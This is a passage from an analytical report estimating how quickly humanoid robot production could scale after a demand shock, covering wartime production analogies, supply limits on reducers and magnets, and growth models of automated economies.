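The fighters and tanks are useful comparisons for robots because they are also complicated machines with many moving parts. American car factories switched to military production, much as they might switch to robots. Output grew for years, then fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped.

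Synthetic rubber grew faster because the industry started from almost nothing. Building it still took four years, even with massive government funding. Humanoid manufacturing is also starting small, so this case may be more relevant than an outlier would usually be.

FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, had the smallest acceleration in the table. Yet their manufacturers started in small workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to make more than two million drones a year. Production of simple machines can evidently expand before large plants are built. Humanoids have far more joints and are harder to assemble, so their makers probably could not do the same.

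### From 200,000 humanoids to millions

Denain and Rivière apply this acceleration to an imagined shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid growth will have slowed by then to a doubling time of nine months, and that the world will be making about 200,000 a year. The calculation takes four steps:

1. A nine-month doubling time means that output multiplies by 2 to the power of 12/9, or about 2.5, each year.
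2. The shock multiplies this growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which raises it to between 3.5 and 5.5.
3. Over three years, output multiplies by 3.5 cubed (about 43) to 5.5 cubed (about 166). Keeping the unrounded factors gives 44 to 170.
4. Starting from 200,000, output reaches roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million.

Without a shock, the same starting point and a nine-month doubling time would give an output of 3.2 million robots in 2030. The shock therefore raises output that year by a factor of about three to ten. Market researchers forecast much lower output than either scenario. Smart Analytics Global expects about 500,000 robots, IDC more than 750,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. They presumably do not assume that robots will soon be able to do most manual jobs.

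The result depends heavily on which historical cases are included in the range. Output would reach only about 5 million robots a year with the drones' acceleration of 1.2, but would exceed 300 million with synthetic rubber's 4.65, which is hardly believable.

Multiplying the growth factors is also a problem because humanoid production would already be growing at 2.5x a year. Rubber production was flat before the war, so a large acceleration still left it growing at 4.65x a year. For humanoids, the top of the range gives 5.5x, faster than any product in the table. Even the bottom, 3.5x, is faster than everything except US tanks and synthetic rubber. If humanoid production grew at 2.8x a year, as American fighter production did, it would reach about 4.4 million a year by the end of 2030. The shipments IDC counted did grow by 5.3x in the year to mid-2026, but from fewer than 5,000 robots in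 six months.

Robots also have to accumulate before they can replace many workers. If growth were smooth, manufacturers would build a total of about 7 to 20 million humanoids over the three years. If two billion people do physical work, 20 million robots would be one for every hundred workers. Musk guesses that each robot will be about five times as productive as a person, since it could work for more of the day. If so, the 20 million would do the work of 100 million people, or 5% of the total. Human labour would still be necessary almost everywhere three years after robots became capable of replacing it.

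In May 2026, Musk forecast that there would be at least 100 million humanoids in the world in five years. In this example, the total would reach about 100 million by the end of 2031 if the shock came in 2027 and the fastest growth continued for a fourth year. His forecast is therefore conceivable, but it requires both an early breakthrough in what robots can do and a faster expansion than any in the table.

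Uncertainty about current counts changes the timeline only modestly, because output would be growing so quickly. If the world were already making 400,000 humanoids a year when the shock came, rather than 200,000, it would reach any later level only five to seven months sooner. Counting only full-size robots makes a larger difference. If one in six of the 200,000 were full-size, as in Frost & Sullivan's count for early 2026, the starting point would be about 33,000, and reaching the same output of full-size robots would take 13 to 17 months longer.

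### Why wartime comparisons could mislead

Robots could scale up faster than weapons did because they would be worth more to their buyers. A machine that could replace a manual worker for a fraction of the cost would attract almost unlimited demand. Manufacturers could raise far more money than they did for shells or tanks, and would have strong reasons to spend it on overtime, duplicate suppliers and spare production lines. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, but an AI able to do all remote work could take over much of the design and planning, and the robots might eventually help to build factories.

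On the other hand, wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. A carmaker today can keep building cars if they are more profitable, and suppliers can keep selling motors to other customers. Governments were also the main buyers of weapons, so factory owners knew who would buy their output. Robot makers would have to persuade thousands of employers, many of whom would want a long trial first. A robot maker might also build fewer factories than the initial demand justified if it feared that orders would collapse once most employers had their robots.

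The choice of cases may also make rapid expansion look too easy. People remember the American war effort because it succeeded, and a list of famous expansions tends to leave out the ones that stalled. Denain and Rivière also looked at more distant examples, including satellites, weight-loss drugs and shortages during the Covid pandemic, but did not use them to set the range.

Peacetime growth in industrial robots has been much slower. According to Bruna, Chinese factories installed about 15,000 in 2010 and 295,000 in 2024, so yearly installations doubled about every three and a quarter years. China had the fastest-growing robot market and strong government support. But those robots could do only a narrow range of jobs, so limited demand probably slowed growth more than any difficulty in making them.

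## What factories, parts and robots would be needed

On fairly generous assumptions, about 333 million robots could do the work of a billion manual workers. This assumes that each robot works as fast as a person and covers three eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, so that it replaces three full-time workers. It would work 120 of the 168 hours in a week, leaving 48 for charging and repairs.

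Factories making 10 million robots a year would complete this stock in 33 years if robots never wore out. If each robot lasts five years, the number in use would stop growing at 50 million, enough to replace 150 million workers, because from the sixth year every new robot would replace a worn-out one. The table compares this with output that starts at 10 million a year and doubles every year. All figures are in millions.

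| Year | In service, constant output | Built that year, doubling output | In service, doubling output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| 5 | 50 | 160 | 310 |
| 6 | 50 | 320 | 620 |

With yearly doubling, the stock passes 333 million early in the sixth year. Keeping it there then takes about 67 million replacements a year, roughly 4,000 times the number of humanoids built in 2025.

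Output of 320 million in the sixth year would be almost five times the number of replacements needed. Unless demand kept growing, most of the factories would then stand idle. Investors who expected this would build fewer factories, so the last part of the expansion would probably be slower than the first. If factories stopped expanding at 67 million a year, they could build the whole stock in five years and then keep running to replace it.

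Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Robots needed | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 333 million | 67 million |
| Two shifts instead of three | 500 million | 100 million |
| Half a person's speed | 667 million | 133 million |
| Five workers replaced by each robot (Elon Musk's guess) | 200 million | 40 million |
| Three-year working life | 333 million | 111 million |
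| Ten-year working life | 333 million | 33 million |

Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If robots had to replace two billion workers and each covered only two shifts, the world would need a billion robots and, if each lasted five years, 200 million replacements a year. That lifespan is mostly a guess, because nobody has yet run a large fleet of humanoids for five years.

### An estimate from the weight of cars

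Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that existing industry could supply robots on this scale. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the weight of the cars that the world already makes:

1. Factories make about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of finished machinery.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make about 1.7 billion robots.
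3. Todd assumes that converted factories would be only half as productive, which leaves about 840 million. He rounds this to a billion a year.

Todd thinks converting car factories to make robots could perhaps take less than five years, because the profits would be enormous. He puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would then bring the cost down to about $10,000. If car factories could not be used, he expects the expansion to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. Output in 2026 will probably be between 50,000 and 100,000, which leaves about 14 doublings.

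In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's estimate, one reader pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a whole car in a much smaller machine, so its parts need more machining time per kilogram. Another reader suggested assuming twice as much processing per kilogram, and Todd agreed that he should have done so. This change lowers the estimate to about 420 million robots a year. If only half the car factories converted, because people still wanted cars, the total would fall to about 210 million.

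That would still be three times the replacements needed in the original illustration. But the factor of two is a guess, and weight is a poor measure of the work involved. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces such as body panels, while much of a humanoid's is in its joints.

A reader of Todd's original post objected that final assembly rarely limits a factory's output. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and one missing part can stop the line. The reader also expected each robot to need a long calibration, and thought the move from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is a good one, but the 20-year estimate is less convincing because the reader imagined a robot with 240 independent movements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives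 a figure of 20 to 30 movements for a typical humanoid in comments to the US Department of Commerce.

CSET gives a typical humanoid battery as 2–4 kilowatt-hours, so a billion robots a year would need 2–4 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. The world already makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Todd also passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would require ten times the current supply of lithium for batteries, which looks too high.

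Repairs are a more serious omission. In the same online discussion, a reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and would probably go through two engines and three transmissions. Todd conceded that hardware could cost twice his estimate. Repairs would also slow growth in the number of robots. If each robot needed one replacement set of gearboxes during its life, a given supply of gearboxes would support only half as many robots.

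### Buildings and staff

The Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière is a bottom-up estimate of what it would take to assemble 10 million humanoids a year. The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is no constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years.

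Converting an existing car plant saves Western manufacturers a lot of time. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière estimate six to ten months for a complete refit in the United States. Conversion is less of an advantage in China, where a new building can be ready just as quickly.

Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space needed from RoboFab, a factory of about 6,500 square metres where the American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that the plant will reach 60% of this target, or just under one robot per square metre per year. This is similar to car factories, which make about one car per square metre. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take a little over 10 million square metres, or about 20 very large Tesla plants.

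RoboFab makes only 150–500 robots a year, so this density is still a projection. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTech began production on 12 September 2026 at a factory in Liuzhou, China, that covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year. That is 0.7 robots a year per square metre, about a quarter less than Denain and Rivière assume. At that density, making ten million robots a year would need 14 million square metres, or a thousand plants the size of the one in Liuzhou.

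UBTech may be able to build more robots than its rated capacity of 10,000 a year. The company claims that a robot comes off the line every ten minutes, so 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift per working day. Two more shifts could in principle triple output from the same floor, if suppliers and testing kept up. Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports that each robot undergoes more than four hours of tests, so at least 24 must be on test at any moment.

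The plant also supports the estimate of Chinese building times. In a post quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTech wrote that it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months. In November 2025, the company had planned for a capacity of 5,000 in 2026 and 10,000 only in 2027, according to its release in AAP, *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*.

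However, it is easier to announce capacity than to use it. UBTech sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, a pace that would use less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity. CSET reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would install a million robots in its factories by 2014, but had installed 40,000 by 2016.

Floor space can also be used to check Todd's weight-based estimate. Car factories make about one car per square metre a year, so the world's car factories cover roughly 84 million square metres. If they all made humanoids at Denain and Rivière's output per square metre, they would produce about 80 million a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. At UBTech's output per square metre, they would produce about 60 million. Robots are much smaller than cars, so manufacturers might learn to fit more production into each building. But these lower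 figures come from plants designed for humanoids, and they are close to the 67 million replacements in the original illustration.

Finding enough workers looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants for 10 million robots a year, and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running the plants may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per robot, making 10 million a year would take nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer workers per robot. Even 800,000 would be a small number if AI had recently displaced millions of office workers, though parts suppliers would need staff too.

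### What moves a joint

Every powered joint in a robot has an actuator, the assembly that moves it. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. A typical actuator contains an electric motor, gearing and sensors. Small motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and increases the force.

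Humanoid designers can choose between three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one. It is strong and suits joints that carry a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. A cycloidal reducer has a disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins. It withstands shocks well, but it is heavy. A strain-wave reducer presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth, so one turn of the motor moves the joint by only a tooth or two. It is compact and precise, so it is useful in wrists, but the thin cup eventually develops metal fatigue.

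Some legs and arms use a roller screw instead, which converts the motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. Robots also need encoders to measure the angle of each joint and torque sensors to measure the twisting force on it.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number a fairly simple humanoid needs. The results assume that every part produced goes into humanoids.

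| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Many other parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are also available in far larger quantities than robot makers could soon use.

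Public data on these industries is poor, so the ceilings are rough. CSET considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because each company's robots use a different set of components. Denain and Rivière think their figures for motors, roller screws and sensors are probably too low.

### Why reducers set the first limit

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six, so current supply could equip 500,000 robots a year. The same robot uses four cycloidal reducers, and world output of 2 million gives the same limit. They calculated that this was about 30 times humanoid output in 2025. Output has since grown, and the limit is now five to ten times the number of humanoids expected for 2026. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in another 14 to 20 months.

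Part of this calculation may be based on the wrong kind of robot. According to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), most industrial robots use cycloidal reducers, but humanoids almost never do because they weigh too much. Removing them from the design doesn't raise the limit by much. The robot in the calculation needs 22 reducers, including 12 strain-wave units. If designers could freely swap planetary and strain-wave reducers, the 15 million of these two types that the world makes each year would equip about 680,000 robots. Including cycloidal reducers would raise this to about 770,000.

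McKinsey also disagrees with Denain and Rivière about which reducer is scarcest. McKinsey's analysts worry most about strain-wave reducers, because few companies make them and new production lines need special tooling, precise measuring equipment and lengthy customer approval. They think production of cycloidal reducers is easier to expand. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge scarcity by current output or by how hard it is to increase. Both analyses still place precision gearing among the parts most likely to limit robot production.

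Other robots would compete with humanoids for the same gearing. Denain and Rivière's central estimate is that factories could make 8–15 million four-legged robots a year after three years of intense demand. Their figures imply four planetary reducers in each, so eight million of these robots would use the same number of planetary reducers as 5.3 million humanoids. But a robot with two arms on a wheeled base has no legs, so it would need fewer reducers than a humanoid, and it might do most of the same factory work.

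Reducer production can grow. Manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms, unlike chipmakers, who work in nanometres. Chinese companies have entered the market with low prices and heavy investment, and they can improve designs quickly because their suppliers and customers are often nearby. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans, which would support 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. They consider a rise of 10 to 30 times plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5–15 million a year.

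A thirtyfold rise in three years means output more than triples every year, faster than American fighter production grew in the Second World War. A tenfold rise over the same period requires growth of about 2.2x a year, which seems much more believable. Some spare capacity may already exist, since humanoid.guide lists overcapacity among the industry's risks and describes a price war among Chinese suppliers.

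Suppliers currently have little reason to invest more. McKinsey says orders for humanoid parts are too small to justify dedicated production lines, and prices stay high because those lines don't exist. CSET adds that suppliers with larger customers, such as aircraft makers, will serve those customers first. A demand shock would justify dedicated lines if robot makers could promise large orders for several years.

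Roller screws could become the next limit. McKinsey considers their supply even more at risk than that of strain-wave reducers, because few companies make them and substitutes are limited. humanoid.guide traces the difficulty to a single manufacturing operation, so the companies with capacity for it will largely determine who can supply humanoid legs. Designers can avoid the problem by driving the leg with ordinary rotary actuators, as many already do.

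### What dexterous hands would add

The 500,000 limit applies to robots with simple hands. Tesla's latest design has many small actuators in its hands, though sources disagree about the number. Denain and Rivière give about 50 per hand, while McKinsey counts 50 in the two hands together and another 28 in the body.

If each of those 50 needed a reducer, the total per robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation would more than triple, from 22 to 72. If each hand had 50, the total would be 122. Finger reducers are much smaller than knee reducers, so existing factories could not simply switch to making them, and hand production would have a separate supply limit.

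Tiny motors might be another bottleneck. Many robot fingers use motors whose windings have no iron core, and humanoid.guide reports that only a handful of companies in the world can supply them. Newer hands may need four times as many motors as older ones.

Robots without such hands could still do a lot of useful work. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where full dexterity is often unnecessary. The Physical Intelligence robots that spread peanut butter and used keys had only simple grippers. Manufacturers could therefore build millions of simpler robots first. Jobs that depend on nimble fingers would stay with people for longer, even if the AI needed to do them already existed.

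### Magnets and export controls

Almost every motor in a humanoid depends on magnets, which Denain and Rivière do not list among their limits. The strongest kind, neodymium-iron-boron, lets a small motor produce a lot of force. Weaker magnets would require larger, heavier motors. CafeF's *Điểm nghẽn chính trong việc sản xuất hàng loạt robot hình người* (2026), a Vietnamese report, cites an estimate that adding 200 grams at the ankle can force designers to add up to 1.3 kilograms elsewhere. According to the report, one complex humanoid contains 3.5–4 kilograms of magnets, about as much as two electric cars.

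At 4 kilograms each, 10 million humanoids would need 40,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Ekonomim's Turkish article *Robot üretimindeki artış metal kıtlığı nedeniyle yavaşlayabilir* quotes Ryan Castilloux of the consultancy Adamas Intelligence, who calculated that 10 billion robots would require more than 100 times the world's current yearly magnet output. One year's output would therefore supply somewhat fewer than 100 million robots. Building 10 million humanoids would take a little over a tenth of that output, and the 67 million replacements in the original illustration would take more than two-thirds.

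CafeF gives a much more alarming figure, also from Adamas, reporting that magnet production would have to grow 186-fold to supply hundreds of millions of robots a year. That cannot be right if each robot needs 4 kilograms of magnets. If 500 million robots a year required 186 times current world output, that output would be about 11,000 tonnes, enough for fewer than six million electric cars, and the world makes many more than that. The multiple fits a total of about 10 billion robots much better.

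The total supply of magnets is thus unlikely to prevent production from reaching 10 million robots a year. Access is a more immediate problem for manufacturers outside China, which makes over 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to IT-Online's *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* (2026). The rest of the world's output could supply perhaps 5–10 million humanoids a year, but only if carmakers, wind turbine makers and armed forces used none of it.

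China used this position in April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength in hot motors. Within weeks, Musk told investors that the licences had disrupted production of Tesla's Optimus robot, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi*. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reported in November 2025 that the licences were still required.

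In October 2025 China announced a much broader set of controls. One rule would have required foreign companies to get China's permission to export goods from other countries if the goods contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material. Others covered magnet-making equipment, including furnaces, as O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) explains. The equipment rules would have made it harder for other countries to build their own magnet factories.

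After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A further renewal is uncertain. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the US government announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on China, while the two countries were still negotiating over their trade truce.

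Even during the suspension, a manufacturer could not count on getting magnets. CursDeGuvernare reports that Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell by 21% in August 2026. The article draws on an analysis that promotes an American rare-earth company, and one month's trade figures can be misleading. Still, the licensing system allows China to slow deliveries whenever it wants.

American demand for non-Chinese magnets is also about to rise. NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics* reports that the US Department of Defense will face tighter limits on buying Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027. Weapons makers may therefore outbid robot makers for the small supply made outside China.

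The shortage could disappear over a longer period. The market researcher IDTechEx expects US magnet production to grow more than twentyfold by 2037, helped by $7 billion of government investment, and China's share of world capacity to fall to 75%. IT-Online reports that IDTechEx sees a risk of too many magnet factories, because it expects world demand to grow only 1.5 times in ten years. That warning depends on humanoids remaining fairly scarce, because a robot boom on the scale of the original illustration would by itself add more demand than the growth IDTechEx expects.

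China also depends on foreign suppliers, though for different parts. The Body Problem, a newsletter, cites a US government commission's finding from November 2025 that China imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, mostly from Japan and Europe. Chinese manufacturers are replacing these imports. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. A complete break in trade would slow production on both sides but would probably hurt American robot makers more.

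### Output three years after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière combine factories and parts in a second estimate for the same imagined demand shock at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 putting up plants and expanding the supply of reducers, which leaves about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. By then, the yearly rate of humanoid production could be:

- 1.5–3 million, which Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. Planned growth in reducer output would be enough.
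- 5–10 million, which they consider plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time.
- Above 15 million, which would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

The plausible range is lower than the 10–30 million that the same researchers get from wartime growth rates, because those rates don't separately include the time needed to build plants and expand parts supply. It is still far above ordinary market forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects humanoid sales to reach about 6.5 million a year only in 2035, according to CursDeGuvernare.

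Todd's figure of a billion robots a year is at least a hundred times higher than the plausible range. The extra time he allows explains little of the gap. If output reached 10 million at the end of 2030, it would have to grow about ninefold in each of the next two years to reach his unrounded 840 million five years after the shock. Most of the gap comes from parts. At 22 reducers per robot, a billion robots a year would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times current annual output. Cars contain far less of this kind of gearing, so converting car factories would supply buildings, presses and skilled workers, but not the joints.

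The two estimates also measure different things. Todd estimates roughly how much machinery the world's industry could make if it were all devoted to robots, while Denain and Rivière estimate what companies could deliver by a certain date. Denain and Rivière's approach is much more useful for the first few years after a breakthrough. Over a decade, suppliers could build new reducer factories many times over, and the amount of metal and machinery might matter more. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out any speed-up from advanced AI or from robots helping to build more robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

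Without such help, the stock would remain small for years. If yearly output rose smoothly from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million at the end of 2030, factories would have built about 6 million humanoids by then. Working three shifts, they could replace about 18 million people, fewer than 2% of the billion workers in the original illustration. If output then doubled every year, the stock would reach 333 million around the end of 2035, eight years after the shock. If output instead grew by 30% a year, a rate Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take until 2041.

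A later breakthrough would probably mean a shorter wait. If reducer output quadruples by 2030 as planned, manufacturers responding to a breakthrough that year would start with enough reducers for about 2 million humanoids a year, up from 500,000 now. They would also have more finished plants and more experience of what breaks.

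## What growth models say about robots building robots

Most of the production estimates so far assume that people design and staff the robot factories. If robots could do that work too, each batch could help build the next, and output would no longer depend on how many workers a country had. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion, in which growth speeds up as automated factories build more automated factories. Most estimates of how long such an economy could take to double fall between one and three years. These estimates assume that machines can do all the work, so they are much weaker evidence about whether an industrial explosion will happen.

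### Why automating labour changes growth

Suppose that in the production function from the discussion of wages, Y = A·L^a·K^b, b is one-third and the number of workers, L, is fixed. Eight times as much capital then only doubles output (8 to the power of one-third is 2), because there is nobody to run the extra machines. If machines can do the workers' jobs, a society can build more labour as well as more capital. Output then rises in proportion to capital, eightfold in this example. Economists call this an AK model, after the simplified equation Y = A·K.

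In an AK economy, the growth rate is A times the share of output that people reinvest, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. With three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, A is one-third. If people reinvested a fifth of output and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth would be under 2%. Full automation therefore produces explosive growth only if people also reinvest much more than they do now and put the money into things that make more machines. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. He thinks people would reinvest more under full automation because new factories would no longer run short of staff.

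Several economists accept this reasoning if automation is complete. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that a larger economy also produces more ideas. If capital, labour and ideas all grow with the economy, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, calls the argument strong but inconclusive, because something besides a shortage of workers may be limiting growth today.

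### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct them. The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts all private US equipment and structures at about $27 trillion.

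Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years for factories to produce as much as their own capital is worth. (The note's summary table prints this ratio upside down.) Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result:

- Building factories quickly costs more, which lengthens the doubling time slightly.
- The calculation leaves out wages, very roughly half of the cost of production. Robots would probably cost less than workers, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh what remains.
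- Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

They conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the last adjustment, which is also the hardest to check.

Their second estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might earn six times as much, or $240,000, because working day and night would triple the value of its work and matching the most productive workers would double it again. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

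Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short. Today's robot prices spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, new factories would have to earn back their cost within that year, so this part of the price would be about ten times as high. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of the one to two years they take now. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years. Free engineering work by AI might then halve the cost of each robot, which brings the estimate back to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first.

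The note gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doublings would take, with around a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix, after allowing for real-world conditions. The longer estimate looks safer for the early period, since the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years per doubling.

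Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate later as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. They base their estimate of that limit on animals. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but it is weak evidence about factories, which need steel and concrete.

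### Why a six-week payback is not a six-week doubling

Binder gives a much shorter payback time of six weeks. This assumes a robot that costs $30,000 to produce and does $30 of work an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, earning about $263,000. Davidson and Hadshar's robot earns nearly as much, so almost all of the difference in payback time comes from the price of the robot. The few humanoids that companies bought for production work in early 2026 cost about $65,000 each. At that price, a robot that could do a person's work without stopping would pay for itself in 13 weeks, but these robots can't do that.

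A short payback period shows that employers would want robots badly, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the economy could supply them, because it values a robot's work at today's wages. If robots became so common that an hour of their work sold for $3, the same $30,000 machine would take over a year to earn back its cost. The supply of steel and electricity would also limit production, however much robots earned. Estimating the growth rate of the whole system requires knowing how much capital every industry in the supply chain needs.

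### Input-output tables and the von Neumann rate

Binder's growth estimates start from the same input-output tables as his breakdown of industrial labour. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles such tables, along with records of the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. The latest detailed tables cover 2017.

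The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth that an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything it made. An invented economy with only two industries, machines and electricity, shows how this works. Making one machine a year requires one machine already in a factory and one unit of electricity. Generating that unit requires half a machine, in the form of a generator. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy has 150 machines, it grows fastest with 100 in factories and 50 generating electricity:

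1. The 100 factory machines make 100 new machines a year and use 100 units of electricity.
2. The 50 generators produce exactly 100 units.
3. Fifteen of the new machines replace those that wear out.
4. The other 85 increase the stock, so the growth rate is 85/150, or 0.57 a year.

This is the von Neumann growth rate. New machines start work immediately and help make others, so growth compounds within the year. The stock doubles in 1.2 years (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.57).

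The growth rate would be 0.9 if we counted only the factories, because 100 machines would make 100 more and ten would be lost. The need for generators lowers the rate to 0.57. Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate leaves out this kind of capital, since manufacturers rely on power stations, mines and railways that other industries own.

Robots add to the capital the economy needs. Suppose every machine needed a robot to run it, and each robot took a tenth as much work to make as a machine. The economy would then need the equivalent of 165 machines to make 100 machines a year, and annual growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.51. Robots that take so little work to make slow growth only slightly, because most of the capital is in the machines they operate.

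With many industries, the same calculation becomes x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x, where x lists the output of each industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital stock required. The von Neumann rate is the value of g that solves the equation with positive output in every industry.

### How fast the US version could grow

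Binder applies this method to 398 US industries and adds two more for robots and computing. He keeps 2017 production methods but replaces every worker with machines. The table shows how the growth rate changes as he adds more realistic conditions one at a time. In the round-the-clock case, factories run as they might in a war, with stops for maintenance and cooling.

| Conditions included so far | Growth rate, present working hours | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
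|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to arrive | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robot costs have surprisingly little effect on growth. Even if robots and computing cost ten times Binder's central estimate, the economy would double in about two years at present working hours, before the later adjustments. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

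People's consumption affects growth more than anything else in the table. Binder estimates its effect with a standard economic rule, under which the best growth rate is (g − ρ)/η. Here g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a von Neumann rate of 0.59 becomes about 0.33, close to the last row. At present working hours, the last row implies a doubling time of three years. In a simpler example from Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

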